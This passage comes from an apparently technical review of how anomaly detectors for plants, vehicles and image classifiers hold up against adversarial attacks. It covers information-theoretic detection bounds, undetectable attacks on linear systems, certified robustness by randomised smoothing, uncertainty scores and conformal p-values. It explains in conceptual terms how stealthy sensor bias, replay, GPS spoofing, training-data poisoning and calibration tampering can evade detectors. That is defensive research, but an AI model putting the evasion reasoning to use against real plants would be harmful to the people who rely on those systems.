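Adversarial training also prepares a model only for the kinds of alteration it was trained on. When Li and colleagues doubled the attack budget to 16/255, the AUROC of SaGD fell by less than 7 percentage points, but its error rate at a fixed threshold doubled. At the same budget, the AUROC of Khan and Krawczyk's detector fell from 0.762 to 0.670 on MVTec-AD and from 0.618 to 0.543 on VisA. These declines are gradual, but in Jia and colleagues' experiment, the network trained on large sensor noise failed completely when the noise was smaller.

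A different method of attack can fool an adversarially trained detector even within the same budget. Li and colleagues trained versions of their detector on alterations made by PGD or by FGSM, a simpler, single-step attack. The error rate of these versions averaged more than 80% under every attack except FGSM.

Training on several kinds of alteration might help, but it may not help equally on all inputs. Salehi and colleagues added rotations, shifts and a different limit on the size of the alteration. The AUROC for clean eights rose from 0.924 to 0.956, but the average over all ten digits stayed at 0.975, so the improvement on eights came with losses on other digits.

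Many of the attacks on plants described earlier do not fit the usual budget, which allows a small change to every reading. An intruder who has taken over one controller can change a few readings by any amount but cannot change the rest. A replay may change readings by far more than 1% or 10% of their range. In a slow drift, each step is tiny, but the total eventually exceeds any fixed budget.

Training for a plant would have to include such attacks explicitly, for example by letting the simulated attacker rewrite the readings from every sensor on one controller. JSMA is somewhat closer to this than the attack by Jia and colleagues because it changes only selected readings, but it picks the most influential ones, wherever they are in the plant. No amount of training can help much against a replay of every sensor, because all the replayed readings are genuine.

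## What can be proved about robust detection?

Every robustness score so far depends on which attacks researchers tried, whereas a proof covers every attack of a stated kind, including those nobody has thought of. Some proofs show that no detector can catch certain attacks, and others guarantee that small changes to a detector's input won't change its decision.

### How different must an attack look?

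A detector can only react to differences between attacked and normal data. The total variation distance measures how large those differences are. If p(x) is the probability density of the readings x in normal operation and q(x) is their density under attack, the distance is

TV = ½ ∫ |p(x) − q(x)| dx.

It is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap at all. Khazraei, Pfister and Pajic (2022), in *Attacks on Perception-Based Control Systems*, use it to limit what any detector can achieve. With D for the detection rate and F for the false-alarm rate, their result amounts to

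D − F ≤ TV.

A sensor with only three possible readings shows why:

| Reading | Normal operation | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 30% | 25% |
| Medium | 40% | 40% |
| High | 30% | 35% |

The differences are 5, 0 and 5 percentage points, and half their sum gives a distance of 0.05. A detector does best by flagging the readings that attacks make more common, which here are the high ones. It then catches 35% of attacked readings and has a false-alarm rate of 30%, a gap of 5 points. Flagging the medium readings too would raise both rates equally, and flagging the low ones would narrow the gap.

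No operator would accept a false-alarm rate of 30%. At a rate of 0.1%, if the total variation distance between normal and attack data is 0.05, no detector can catch more than 5.1% of attacks. This limit holds even for a detector built with exact knowledge of both distributions, whereas one trained on normal data is built without knowledge of the attack distribution. A larger network or adversarial training cannot raise the limit.

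Processing the data cannot increase the distance either, but it can reduce it. For example, a LiDAR detector that receives only the perception software's bounding boxes cannot use a difference in the raw points that the boxes do not preserve.

The bound is hard to use as a test of a real plant, because calculating the distance requires knowing the distribution of the attacker's data. It is more useful for working out which attacks no detector can catch, and what extra data would make them detectable.

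### Watching for longer

One way to get more data is to wait. Suppose a level sensor's noise has a standard deviation of 2 mm and an attacker adds a constant 0.25 mm. For a single reading, the distance between normal and attacked data is 0.05. If the noise is independent from one reading to the next, averaging n readings divides its standard deviation by √n but leaves the bias unchanged. The table shows the effect at a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per decision:

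| Readings averaged | Distance | Limit from the bound | Best possible detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 5.1% | 0.15% |
| 100 | 0.47 | 47% | 3.3% |
| 1,000 | 0.95 | 95% | 81% |
| 3,600 | over 0.999 | 100% | over 99.9% |

The last column is the exact optimum for this example. It is often far below the general limit, so a large distance does not guarantee good detection at a low false-alarm rate.

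At one reading per second, an hour is enough to detect the bias, but only if the detector's estimate of the normal average is accurate to within a small fraction of a millimetre.

To stay hidden indefinitely, an attacker has to limit the evidence that builds up over the whole attack. Khazraei and colleagues measure this evidence with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which cannot fall when a detector takes more readings into account. They prove that D − F never exceeds ε if the divergence for the entire attack stays below

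ln(1 / (1 − ε²)).

For ε = 0.05, the limit is 0.0025. The constant bias in the example adds about 0.008 with every reading, so it fails this conservative test on the first reading. An earlier definition of a stealthy attack limited only the average divergence per time step, so the total could keep growing and a detector that ran for long enough might notice the attack.

Longer observation does not always help, though. Khazraei and colleagues derive conditions under which an attacker can force a system out of its safe region while every detector does only slightly better than guessing. The attacker must know the system's equations of motion, and the system must be unstable without its controller, as many drones are. The attack is easier to hide if the controller normally brings the system back to its target quickly.

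Extra sensors, like extra time, can't reduce the divergence, and they increase it if the attacker can't falsify them consistently. In the tank, a pressure gauge on a separate network would provide evidence that no amount of averaging the level readings could.

### Attacks that match normal operation

At a distance of zero, detection is no better than guessing. Pasqualetti, Dörfler and Bullo (2012), in *Attack Detection and Identification in Cyber-Physical Systems*, work out when an attacker can achieve this in a linear system, where the effects of different inputs simply add up. Their attacker knows the system completely, including its current state, and may interfere with the plant as well as the readings. An attack u is undetectable if

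y(x₁, u, t) = y(x₂, 0, t) at all times t.

Here y(x, u, t) stands for the readings at time t when the system starts in state x. The equation means that some normal run of the plant, perhaps from a different starting state, would have produced exactly the same readings.

Suppose a thief drains a tank so that its level falls by 0.5 mm per second, and alters the level reading to cancel the drop. The reading is then the same as if nobody had touched the tank. No analysis of that reading can reveal the theft until the tank runs dry, but an independent flow meter on the drain could. Pasqualetti and colleagues constructed a similar attack that steals water from a reservoir in a standard simulated water network.

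They also prove that a detector should follow the readings over time. If someone opens a drain, a detector that examines each moment separately will miss it, because the level at any given moment is a possible one. Using a model of the plant's dynamics, a detector can identify that the level is falling while the valves are set to keep it steady. To evade this detector, the attacker has to keep the false readings consistent with those dynamics throughout the attack. This agrees with the earlier tests, in which the detector that compared several sensors at several points in time resisted the crude false signals.

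### Secret test signals

Operators can make normal operation harder to imitate by adding a test signal that the attacker doesn't know. They might open the tank's inlet valve for a few seconds at random moments, each time raising the level by 3 mm. A replayed recording would show rises at the wrong times, so the detector could detect the replay.

The thief in the example would still go unnoticed, even without knowing about the test signal. The false reading is the live reading plus the amount drained, and the live reading already includes each 3 mm rise.

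Pasqualetti and colleagues prove that, for linear systems in general, a test signal does not expose an attack that would otherwise look like normal operation, because the readings are the sum of the attack's effect and the test signal's effect. Random noise in the plant enters the equations in the same way, so it does not expose the attack either. They conclude that a replay, which a test signal can reveal, is not the worst attack a plant might face.

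Test signals can still be useful against replays, which require little knowledge of the plant, whereas the undetectable attack requires a good model and exact control over the readings. The proof also depends on linearity, which means that the effects of an attack and a test signal add up. They may not in a real plant, where valves stick and pumps have a maximum speed, and the theorem does not cover that case.

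### Detecting a false reading and correcting it

Detecting an attack is easier than working out which readings are false. Pasqualetti and colleagues prove that an attacker who controls k points in a linear system can make the source of the attack impossible to identify if and only if some attack on at most 2k points would be undetectable.

If a tank has three level sensors and an attacker raises one reading by 200 mm, the operators can identify the false reading by comparing it with the other two. If the attacker raises two readings by 200 mm, the sensors still clearly disagree, but the operators can't tell whether two are too high or one is too low. If the attacker raises all three by 200 mm, the readings agree, so comparing them doesn't reveal the attack.

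A theorem about image classifiers has a similar factor of two. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2022) considers a classifier that may reject an input instead of labelling it. The classifier is robust at distance e around an image if it labels the original correctly and, for every alteration up to size e, either labels the altered image correctly or rejects it.

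Tramèr shows how to turn such a detector into an ordinary classifier that never rejects anything and is robust at distance e/2:

1. Run the detector on the input. If it gives a label, use that label.
2. If it rejects the input, search all inputs within e/2 for one that it accepts, and use the label of that one.
3. If there is no such input, pick a label at random.

To see why this works, let x be the original image and x̂ an altered version at most e/2 away. If the detector accepts x̂, the label is correct because x̂ is within e of x. If it rejects x̂, the search must find an accepted image within e/2 of x̂, because x is one. The search may find a different image x′, but x′ is at most e/2 from x̂ and therefore at most e from x. The detector is robust within that distance, so the label it gives x′ is also correct.

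The search would take far too long for a large neural network, so the classifier is impractical, but the theorem helps check whether a detector's reported results are plausible. At the time, the best classifiers trained without extra data labelled about 79% of CIFAR-10 images correctly under alterations of up to 4/255. A detector with 90% accuracy at 8/255 would imply a slow classifier with 90% accuracy at 4/255. A report of such a detector would therefore mean either an unrecognised breakthrough in classification or a test that was too weak.

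When Tramèr applied this check to 14 published detectors, the claims for 12 of them implied a classifier far more robust than any then known. For one detector, Miller and colleagues claimed 75% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against alterations with a Euclidean size of 2.9. The best classifier at the time reached only 30% against alterations half that size. Most of the 14 detectors had not been tested against adaptive attacks, and later attacks broke many of them.

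The check cannot disprove a detector's claimed robustness, since a very slow classifier might be more robust than a fast one. Tramèr argues that this is unlikely, because the robustness of current classifiers seems to depend more on the amount of training data than on computing time. Results for detectors with proven guarantees also fit the theorem well. One certified classifier reached 39% at a distance of 4/255, and a certified detector reached 37% at twice that distance.

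The theorem also works in reverse. A classifier that is robust at e/2 yields a slow detector that is robust at e. The detector rejects any input that has a differently labelled neighbour within e/2. It also rejects unaltered images that have such a neighbour, and these rejections would be false alarms in a machine that relies on it.

#### Does the theorem apply to sensors?

The result applies directly to perception software that labels objects and can reject a suspicious image. It does not limit a plant detector trained only on normal data. The definition of robustness requires correct labels for the original inputs and allows altered ones to be rejected, but it does not require an alarm when readings are false. If "normal" is the only label, a program that always outputs "normal" would meet this definition without ever detecting an attack.

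The proof also needs a measure of distance in which two changes of size e/2 never add up to more than e. The number of altered sensors meets this condition, because changing two readings and then two more changes at most four. Sticker size does not meet it, because one sticker of twice the size cannot cover two small stickers in opposite corners of a road sign. Tramèr therefore leaves sticker attacks as an open question.

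### Guarantees from added noise

Randomised smoothing can prove that a particular decision is stable. It makes many copies of an input, adds fresh random noise with standard deviation σ to every value in each copy, runs the detector on all of them and takes the majority decision. Suppose the detector raises an alarm on a share p of the noisy copies, and p is more than half. As Franco, Korth and colleagues (2023) explain in *Diffusion Denoised Smoothing for Certified and Adversarial Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, the majority decision then cannot change for any alteration smaller than

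R = σ Φ⁻¹(p).

The size of an alteration is the square root of the sum of its squared changes. Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable is below with probability p.

The reason is again the overlap between two distributions, but here it helps the defender. An alteration shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies. If the shift is small compared with the noise, the old and new clouds largely overlap, so the detector receives similar copies and mostly gives the same answers. In the worst case, an alteration of size d reduces the share of alarms from p to

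Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ),

where Φ gives the probability that a standard normal variable stays below a value. With σ = 0.25 and p = 90%, the radius R is 0.32. An alteration of size 0.2 leaves at least 68% of the copies with an alarm, and only at 0.32 can the share fall to half.

The guarantee covers the smoothed detector, not the original one. It is also statistical, because it relies on an estimate of the true share p from a limited number of copies. Franco and colleagues used 10,000 copies per image and accepted a 0.1% chance of error. That much computation could be a problem for a car that has to check ten LiDAR scans a second.

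#### AdvRAD

A detector has to cope with the added noise, and a diffusion model suits this because it learns to remove noise from images. *Adversarially Robust Industrial Anomaly Detection Through Diffusion Model* (Cao, Lin and Chen, 2024) uses one, trained only on flawless products, to find defects in product photographs. The detector, AdvRAD, adds noise to a photograph, removes it and compares the result with the input. The model tends to remove a scratch along with any changes made by an attacker, so the reconstruction error still reveals the defect.

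This avoids a problem that Cao and colleagues found when they also tried cleaning the image before passing it to a separate detector. Gentle cleaning left too many of the attacker's changes in the image, and stronger cleaning removed the defects that the detector was supposed to find.

In tests without certificates, AdvRAD's average AUROC on the MVTec-AD product photographs was 0.939 on clean images and 0.811 under a PGD attack with a budget of 2/255. Five other detectors scored at most 0.023 under the same attack. The budget was a quarter of the 8/255 that Khan and Krawczyk used, so these results are not directly comparable with theirs.

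Cao and colleagues then applied randomised smoothing to four types of product. Their certified AUROC is meant to be a score that no alteration within the stated radius can reduce:

| Product | Noise σ | Radius 0 | Radius 0.1 | Radius 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | 0.125 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0 |
| Grid | 0.25 | 0.996 | 0.982 | 0.982 |
| Toothbrush | 0.125 | 1.000 | 0.972 | 0 |
| Toothbrush | 0.25 | 1.000 | 0.981 | 0.917 |
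| Wood | 0.125 | 0.983 | 0.848 | 0 |
| Wood | 0.25 | 0.960 | 0.792 | 0.667 |
| Bottle | 0.125 | 0.999 | 0.920 | 0 |
| Bottle | 0.25 | 0.665 | 0.288 | 0.124 |

The zeros mean that the method could not guarantee anything at that radius, not that an attack succeeded. Guaranteeing a larger radius requires more noise or a share p closer to 100%, but the number of copies limits how high a share can be established. If all 100 copies agree, for example, one can be 99.9% confident only that the true share is above 93%, which gives a radius of about 1.5σ.

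More noise extends the guarantee but can hide the defect. For bottles, raising σ from 0.125 to 0.25 reduced the AUROC from 0.999 to 0.665 even without an attack, though grids were hardly affected. Cao and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off as a major limitation. A plant would face the same problem, since 20 mm of noise on a level reading would make a 10 mm anomaly hard to recognise.

Cao and colleagues' guarantee also needs a correction. They state it, without a proof, for the average anomaly score over the noisy copies, but randomised smoothing protects the majority decision, which can differ from the decision based on the average. For example, if the threshold is 1 and the score is 1.1 on 60% of the copies and 0 on the rest, the majority decision is to raise an alarm, but the average is 0.66, which is below the threshold. Cao and colleagues calculated their certified scores from the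 average, so these scores should be read with caution.

#### DISTRO

Franco and colleagues certify a detector for a different task, recognising images that belong to none of the categories in the training data. Their system, DISTRO, combines a diffusion model that removes noise, an ordinary image classifier and a second network that separates these images from the rest. On CIFAR-10, DISTRO had an AUROC of 0.987 on clean images and a certified AUROC of 0.890. ProoD, which has the same classifier and second network but no diffusion model, had a certified AUROC of 0.524. On CIFAR-100, DISTRO's certified AUROC fell to 0.594.

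These certified scores count any radius above zero, so they are easier to achieve than a guarantee at a fixed radius, and a high score may mean little. ATOM, an adversarially trained detector in the same comparison, had a certified AUROC of 0.972, but an attack that changed each colour value by at most 0.01 reduced its actual AUROC to 0.447. Both results can hold because a change of 0.01 in all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image has a Euclidean size of 0.55, which can easily exceed the certified radius.

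DISTRO's second network has its own guarantee, which comes from interval bound propagation instead of random noise. This method calculates the lowest and highest value that each unit in the network could take if every input value changed by up to a fixed amount. The final range always contains every possible output, but it is often much too wide, especially in large networks. With changes of up to 0.01 per colour value, the guaranteed AUROC on CIFAR-10 was 0.595.

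### Small alterations and large spoofs

The certified radii are small. A colour photograph of 256 by 256 pixels contains 196,608 values. If each value ranges from 0 to 1, an alteration of size 0.2 spread evenly over the image changes each one by about 0.00045, or roughly a ninth of one step on the usual scale from 0 to 255.

A plant has far fewer values, so the same radius allows larger changes. For 51 readings scaled from 0 to 1, a radius of 0.2 covers a change of 2.8% in every reading or 20% in a single one. But an attacker who holds several readings at false values for several minutes soon exceeds this radius, because every falsified value adds to the total change.

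As with the budget in adversarial training, a larger radius is not necessarily better for a sensor detector. Suppose the tank level runs from 0 to 1,000 mm, scaled to between 0 and 1, and a detector that examines one moment at a time classifies a reading as normal with a certified radius of 0.2. An attacker can then change that reading by almost 200 mm, the whole bias in the earlier drift attack, and the detector is mathematically guaranteed not to raise an alarm. If the detector examines 12 readings together with the same radius, a constant bias can still reach about 58 mm without an alarm.

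Such a certificate is useful when something abnormal is really happening and the attacker can only make small changes to hide it. If a main has burst and the flow meters clearly show it, an attacker cannot silence a certified alarm by altering the readings slightly. When the false reading is itself the attack, operators need the opposite guarantee, that every dangerous change will raise an alarm, and randomised smoothing around normal readings does not provide it.

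A plausible spoof can also be far from the true reading but close to other normal readings. Suppose a forged satellite signal makes a drone's reported position 500 m from its true one, over a street where it has often flown. That change is much too large for any certificate around the true reading to cover. But if the detector receives only the position, the forged reading looks like one from an ordinary flight. The smoothed detector could classify it as normal and issue a valid certificate for that decision.

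## Can uncertainty estimates show when a sensor should not be trusted?

Most of the detectors described so far run alongside the software that uses the sensor data. It takes fewer resources to use that software's own estimate of how likely it is to be wrong. If a car's perception model labels an object "stop sign" with a probability of 99%, the car acts on the label. At 40%, it could slow down, rely on another sensor or hand over control to the driver.

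Suppose a model makes 50 mistakes in 1,000 images, and 40 of them are among the 100 images with the highest uncertainty. If it refuses to label those 100, it makes 10 mistakes in the other 900, and the error rate falls from 5% to 1.1%. This works only if the model tends to be uncertain when it is wrong. An attacker will look for mistakes the model makes with low uncertainty.

### Noise and ignorance

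A prediction can be uncertain because the data are noisy, which statisticians call aleatoric uncertainty. For example, a distant object covers only a few pixels, so even a perfect model might not be able to tell a cyclist from a motorcyclist. Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model hasn't learned, such as a kind of vehicle missing from its training data. More training data reduces epistemic uncertainty but not aleatoric uncertainty.

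In *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models*, Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025) studied attacks on the uncertainty of a Bayesian regression, which keeps a range of plausible parameter values instead of a single best one. With plenty of training data, nearly all the model's uncertainty came from noise, which an attacker cannot increase by altering the input. The researchers therefore cut the training set to ten examples. Most of the alterations that raised the uncertainty moved the input away from those examples.

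### How a model produces the number

Most image classifiers compute a score sₖ for each category and convert the scores into probabilities with the softmax function:

pₖ = exp(sₖ) / Σ exp(sⱼ).

Scores of 4, 2 and 1 give probabilities of 84%, 11% and 4%. *Integrating uncertainty quantification into randomized smoothing based robustness guarantees* (Däubener, Krueger and colleagues, 2024) lists three common ways to turn such probabilities into a single number. The confidence is the highest probability, here 84%. The margin is the gap between the top two, here about 73 percentage points. The entropy, −Σ pₖ ln pₖ, is zero if one category has all the probability and highest if all categories are equally likely. Here it is 0.52, and the maximum for three categories is 1.10.

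These numbers mix noise with ignorance. An ensemble can separate them to some extent. Developers train several networks from different random starting points and compare their answers. If ten networks all give "car" a probability of 50%, the object probably looks ambiguous. If five say 99% and five say 1%, the average is also 50%, but the networks have learned different things about this kind of object. The entropy of the average splits accordingly:

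entropy of the average = average entropy of the networks + disagreement.

The total entropy is 0.69 in both cases. When all ten networks predict 50%, the disagreement is zero. When they split, each network's entropy is only 0.06, and the other 0.64 is disagreement.

Dropout sampling approximates an ensemble using one network. It switches off a random selection of the network's units, records the prediction, and repeats this perhaps 20 times with different selections. This avoids training several networks, but the network must run 20 times for each input.

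Other methods ignore the predicted probabilities and measure how unusual the input is. A network reduces an image to a list of features z before it assigns a category. The Mahalanobis distance compares these features with the average μ of a category in the training data:

D² = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ),

where Σ describes how the features normally vary together. If two independent features have standard deviations of 1 and 0.1, a deviation of 0.5 adds 0.25 to D² in the first feature and 25 in the second. The distance to the nearest category is the uncertainty score.

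A generative model estimates the probability density of the whole input, as the density detectors for plants do. A low likelihood is supposed to mean that the input is unfamiliar.

### High confidence on unfamiliar inputs

Däubener and colleagues cite research showing that standard networks often have high confidence in wrong labels and in labels for images unlike any in their training data. This is partly because a ReLU network eventually becomes linear as the input moves away from the training data, as Bouman and Heskes found in autoencoders. If the scores for "car" and "lorry" differ by 2 at the edge of the training data, the confidence is 88%. If the difference grows in proportion to the distance, it is 20 at ten times the distance, and the confidence exceeds 99.999999%. Softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so its output can't show that none of the categories fits.

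Ensembles and dropout help if their predictions disagree on unfamiliar inputs, but that disagreement is not guaranteed. Networks trained on the same data can learn the same shortcut and make the same mistake.

Likelihood can fail to flag an abnormal input even when the model describes its training data correctly. For example, suppose 100 readings are independent in normal operation, each with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The log density is then a constant minus half the sum of the squared readings. That sum is about 100 for normal data and zero for a flat input, where every reading is at its mean. The flat input would practically never occur in normal operation, but its density is about e⁵⁰ times that of a normal one. Nalisnick and colleagues reported a similar problem with photographs in 2019. Generative models trained on CIFAR-10 gave higher likelihoods to pictures of house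 numbers than to CIFAR-10's own test images. The house numbers vary less from picture to picture, so they lie closer to the centre of the distribution.

An alarm for unusually high likelihoods would catch the flat input, but an attacker could add just enough random noise to bring the likelihood back to normal.

### Raising and lowering uncertainty on purpose

All these scores are calculated from the input, so an attacker who knows the model can follow their gradients, as in the attacks on detectors described earlier. Chen, Li and colleagues (2020) attacked undefended scores this way in *Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks*, the paper that introduced ALOE. They used German traffic signs, CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 as the familiar images and six other collections as the unfamiliar ones. The attack changed each colour value by at most 1/255, one step on the usual scale. For softmax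 scores, it pushed the probabilities of a familiar image towards equality and those of an unfamiliar image towards one category.

The table shows the AUROC before and after the attack. ODIN is a refined version of softmax confidence:

| Score | Traffic signs, before | After | CIFAR-10, before | After | CIFAR-100, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.985 | 0.733 | 0.916 | 0.103 | 0.719 | 0.024 |
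| ODIN | 0.988 | 0.754 | 0.939 | 0.285 | 0.836 | 0.210 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.983 | 0.705 | 0.885 | 0.325 | 0.709 | 0.179 |

After the attack, the traffic-sign results are unacceptable at a practical threshold, even though the scores look tolerable. With the threshold set to accept 95% of the traffic signs, softmax confidence let through 1.1% of unfamiliar images before the attack and 97.6% afterwards. A car could then treat an altered mailbox as a stop sign, or reject a real stop sign and hand control to the driver unnecessarily.

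Chen and colleagues also tested ordinary adversarial examples, which are designed to change the predicted label without regard to the uncertainty score. With thresholds that wrongly reject 5% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images, the detectors they tested rejected only 4% to 13% of these examples. They argue that this is correct behaviour, since the altered image still shows a familiar object. But in a car, a score designed to recognise unfamiliar objects may therefore miss an attack that changes the label of a familiar one.

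Larger networks did not solve the problem. Fort (2022), in *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection*, tested how well a large pretrained vision transformer could tell CIFAR-100 from CIFAR-10, two collections of very similar photographs. With the Mahalanobis distance, its AUROC was 0.980, slightly better than the human score of about 0.96, but it fell to 0.413 after changes of at most 1/255 to the unfamiliar images. With softmax confidence, the AUROC fell from 0.943 to 0.275. The AUROC of CLIP, a model that matches images with text, fell from 0.947 to below 0.1.

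The relative Mahalanobis distance held up best, falling from 0.971 to 0.718. It subtracts the distance to the training data as a whole, which leaves only the differences specific to a category. Averaging the scores of several detectors also helped. But Fort altered only 128 images with a simple attack, so a stronger attack might reduce performance further.

#### Newer attacks on uncertainty

More recent work extends these attacks to models built to estimate uncertainty. Arce and colleagues trained a small Bayesian neural network on handwritten digits and used pictures of letters as unfamiliar inputs. Without an attack, the network's predictions had higher entropy for letters than for digits. Changes to the images with a Euclidean norm of 0.5 nearly erased the difference. Raising the entropy for digits was easier than lowering it for letters, so in this test an attacker could more easily cause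 a needless handover than prevent a justified one. The network had only two layers of ten units, and the figures may not carry over to a large perception model.

Keeping the network's design secret gave little protection in another of their experiments, in which a network predicted wine quality from chemical measurements. An attacker who had the training data but didn't know the design manipulated the prediction almost as well as one who knew everything.

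Even an attack aimed only at the label can raise or lower the uncertainty. *AEGIS* (2026) evaluates a classifier that outputs a range of plausible probabilities for each category, and reports higher entropy on attacked images than on clean ones. In *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP* (2025), three strong attacks lowered both accuracy and entropy on most of 16 image collections, so CLIP was wrong more often and more confident. A rise in entropy under one attack is therefore weak evidence that entropy will rise under another. The CLIP study proposes a form of training that largely restores the expected pattern of higher entropy on attacked images.

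Adversarial training can even make a model do worse under attack if it protects only the label. In *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* (2025), an adversarially trained model was less accurate than an undefended one at every strength of attack on entropy, and it gave the correct answers lower probabilities.

### When the forgery looks real

An attacker may not need to manipulate the uncertainty estimate. If a projector shows a sharp, realistic stop sign on a wall, "stop sign" is the right label for the image, so low uncertainty is appropriate. Similarly, if an attacker forges a dense cloud of LiDAR points in the shape of a car, ten networks trained on real scans may all label it a car. The estimates measure uncertainty about which label fits the data, and the data contain little evidence of where the light came from.

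The Kalman filter shows this in its simplest form. In the earlier drone example, the prediction had a variance of P = 1 m² and the gain was K = 1/4. After the correction, the variance of the estimate is

(1 − K)P = 0.75 m².

The GPS reading does not appear in this formula, so the filter's uncertainty estimate falls by the same amount whether the reading is true or false. If the forged signal is also stronger than the real one and the receiver reports a smaller error variance, say 1 m² instead of 3 m², the gain rises to a half and the variance of the estimate falls to 0.5 m². The drone then follows the forged signal more closely. The residual exposes the attack, but a detector has to check it separately.

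### Conformal p-values

An uncertainty score has no natural threshold. Conformal detection supplies one with a guaranteed false-alarm rate, whatever model produces the score. Operators first compute the scores of n held-out normal readings. For each new reading, they calculate

p = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as high as the new one) / (n + 1).

If 4 of 999 calibration scores are at least as high as the new score, p = 5/1,000 = 0.005. A detector that raises an alarm whenever p is 0.005 or less has a false-alarm rate of at most 0.5%.

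If the new reading is normal, its score comes from the same source as the 999 calibration scores, so it is equally likely to have any rank among the 1,000. It triggers an alarm only if it ranks in the top five, which happens at most 5 times in 1,000. This argument assumes exchangeability, meaning that every order of the 1,000 scores is equally probable, but the scores don't have to follow a bell curve and the model doesn't have to be accurate.

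The guarantee covers only false alarms. A detector that assigned random scores would have the same false-alarm rate, but it would detect just 0.5% of attacks. A p-value of 0.005 also does not mean that an attack is 99.5% likely, because attacks are so rare that most alarms may still be false. The number of calibration scores also limits how small p can get. With 999 scores, p cannot fall below 0.001, which is too high for a detector that makes a decision every second.

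#### How the guarantee fails

A shift in normal operation breaks exchangeability. After a pump wears, for example, new scores tend to be higher than the calibration scores, and the false-alarm rate exceeds the guaranteed limit. Readings from neighbouring seconds are not exchangeable with readings from another day either, so false alarms may cluster even if their long-run rate is correct.

An attacker can break the guarantee by altering normal readings to give them high scores. The proof assumes that normal readings come from the same source as the calibration data, which is not true of readings whose values an attacker has chosen. An attacker who wants to stay hidden doesn't need to break the guarantee. A false reading with a score in the middle of the calibration scores has a p-value of about 0.5, and the guarantee does not ensure that it will be detected.

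An attacker could also tamper with the calibration set. If they add five extremely high scores, then for almost any new score, at least five calibration scores will be higher, so p cannot fall below 0.006 and a detector with a limit of 0.005 would not raise an alarm.

### Testing many images at once

Ranking can also be used to compare whole batches of images, which helps when the evidence in a single image is weak. *USAD* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, 2026) compares a batch of recent images with a trusted set of clean ones. It measures how widely each group's features are spread and how much they change when random noise is added to the images. It then shuffles the images between the two groups many times and recalculates the difference between the groups each time. It raises an alarm if the difference is at least as large as the original one in at most 5% of the groupings, counting the original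 grouping. That proportion is the p-value, and it has the same form as in conformal detection, with shuffled groupings in place of calibration scores.

USAD detected every batch of ten CIFAR-10 images when all ten were altered by PGD with a budget of 4/255, while an earlier method detected 29% of batches. An adaptive attack that also tried to hide the differences reduced USAD's detection rate to 82%, but the rate rose to 99.8% with batches of 20. Combining measures mattered, because the same kind of attack cut the detection rate of the spread measure alone from 100% to 19%. USAD detected only 45% of batches of 50 under another adaptive attack, which kept the alterations very small.

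Detection also becomes harder when the attacker alters only a small share of the images. With a budget of 8/255 and 10% of the images altered, USAD detected 65% of batches of 50 and 96% of batches of 1,000. With 1% altered, it detected only 7% of batches of 1,000, barely more than its false-alarm rate.

Zhou and colleagues list harmless shifts among the method's limitations, because the test checks whether two groups of images differ, and a difference need not come from an attack. They tested the two measures separately on CIFAR-10.1, a newer set of clean photographs for the same ten categories. The measures raised alarms for 7.8% and 9.8% of its batches instead of the intended 5%. When they raised the thresholds until only 1% of these batches triggered an alarm, both measures still detected more than 99% of the batches altered by PGD. Operators could adjust the thresholds in the same way,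 but only for harmless shifts they already have examples of.

A vehicle's camera would be a harder case than these collections of unrelated photographs. While a car waits at a red light, 50 successive frames are almost identical, so their features vary far less than those of a diverse reference set, and the test could raise a false alarm. Even with a valid guarantee, a 5% false-alarm rate is high for continuous use, because a camera that fills a batch every five seconds would cause up to 864 false alarms a day.

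### Where uncertainty helps

Uncertainty scores are most useful when nobody is trying to manipulate them. In Chen and colleagues' tests, before the attacks, softmax confidence separated traffic signs from other pictures with an AUROC of 0.985. A car could use such a score to detect when its camera shows something outside the categories it has learned.

It can also help against a crude attack. Burruss, Ramakrishna and Dubey (2021), in *Deep-RBF Networks for Anomaly Detection in Automotive Cyber-Physical Systems*, built a steering network that can reject an image. The network divides the steering angle into ten ranges and learns a typical set of features for each. If φⱼ is the squared distance between an image's features and those typical of range j, the probability of rejection is

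P(reject) = 1 / Π (1 + exp(λ − φⱼ)),

where Π multiplies the terms for all ten ranges and λ is a positive constant. With λ = 5, an image that exactly matches one range has a rejection probability below 1%. If all ten squared distances are 10, it is about 94%. Softmax would give each range 10% in that second case, but its confidence would rise if one score pulled ahead, however poorly the image matched that range.

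Burruss and colleagues tested the network on a model car one-tenth of normal size, which drove at 0.5 m/s towards black lines placed across its track to mislead the steering. With an ordinary network, the car left the track in 8 of 12 runs. With the new one, it left the track in 2, stopped safely in 7 and completed the course in 3. (The column headings in the paper's table are apparently swapped, but the text confirms that the new network kept the car on the track in 10 runs.)

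On 1,028 recorded images, the network had a precision of 96.4% and a detection rate of 90.8%, compared with 88.5% and 90% for a separate autoencoder. It needed 44 milliseconds for steering and detection together, while the autoencoder took 53 milliseconds for detection alone. These detection results are somewhat optimistic because Burruss and colleagues chose the rejection threshold after seeing the scores for the same images. The black lines weren't designed to keep the rejection probability low, so the test doesn't show how well the car would perform against an attacker who knew about this check.

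The same distances helped find tampered training data. Burruss and colleagues added a yellow note to some pictures of traffic signs and relabelled them as 80 km/h signs, so that a network would learn to misread any sign with such a note. The tampered pictures tended to lie farther from the typical features of the 80 km/h category than genuine pictures of 80 km/h signs did. Ranking by distance separated tampered from genuine pictures perfectly until 43% of the category's data was tampered with, and still had an AUROC of 0.89 at 58%.

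Letting a classifier refuse to answer can also strengthen its mathematical guarantee. Däubener and colleagues combined uncertainty scores with randomised smoothing to certify the distance within which an altered image either keeps its label or gets a high uncertainty score. On CIFAR-10, this distance was up to 20.93% larger than the certified distance for a classifier that always answers. They also certified a distance within which the label stays the same and the uncertainty stays low. A car that can stop safely whenever uncertainty is high can use the first, larger guarantee, but a car that must keep moving needs the second, stricter one, because an attacker could otherwise disable it by making it uncertain.

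## What other safeguards does a safety-critical system need?

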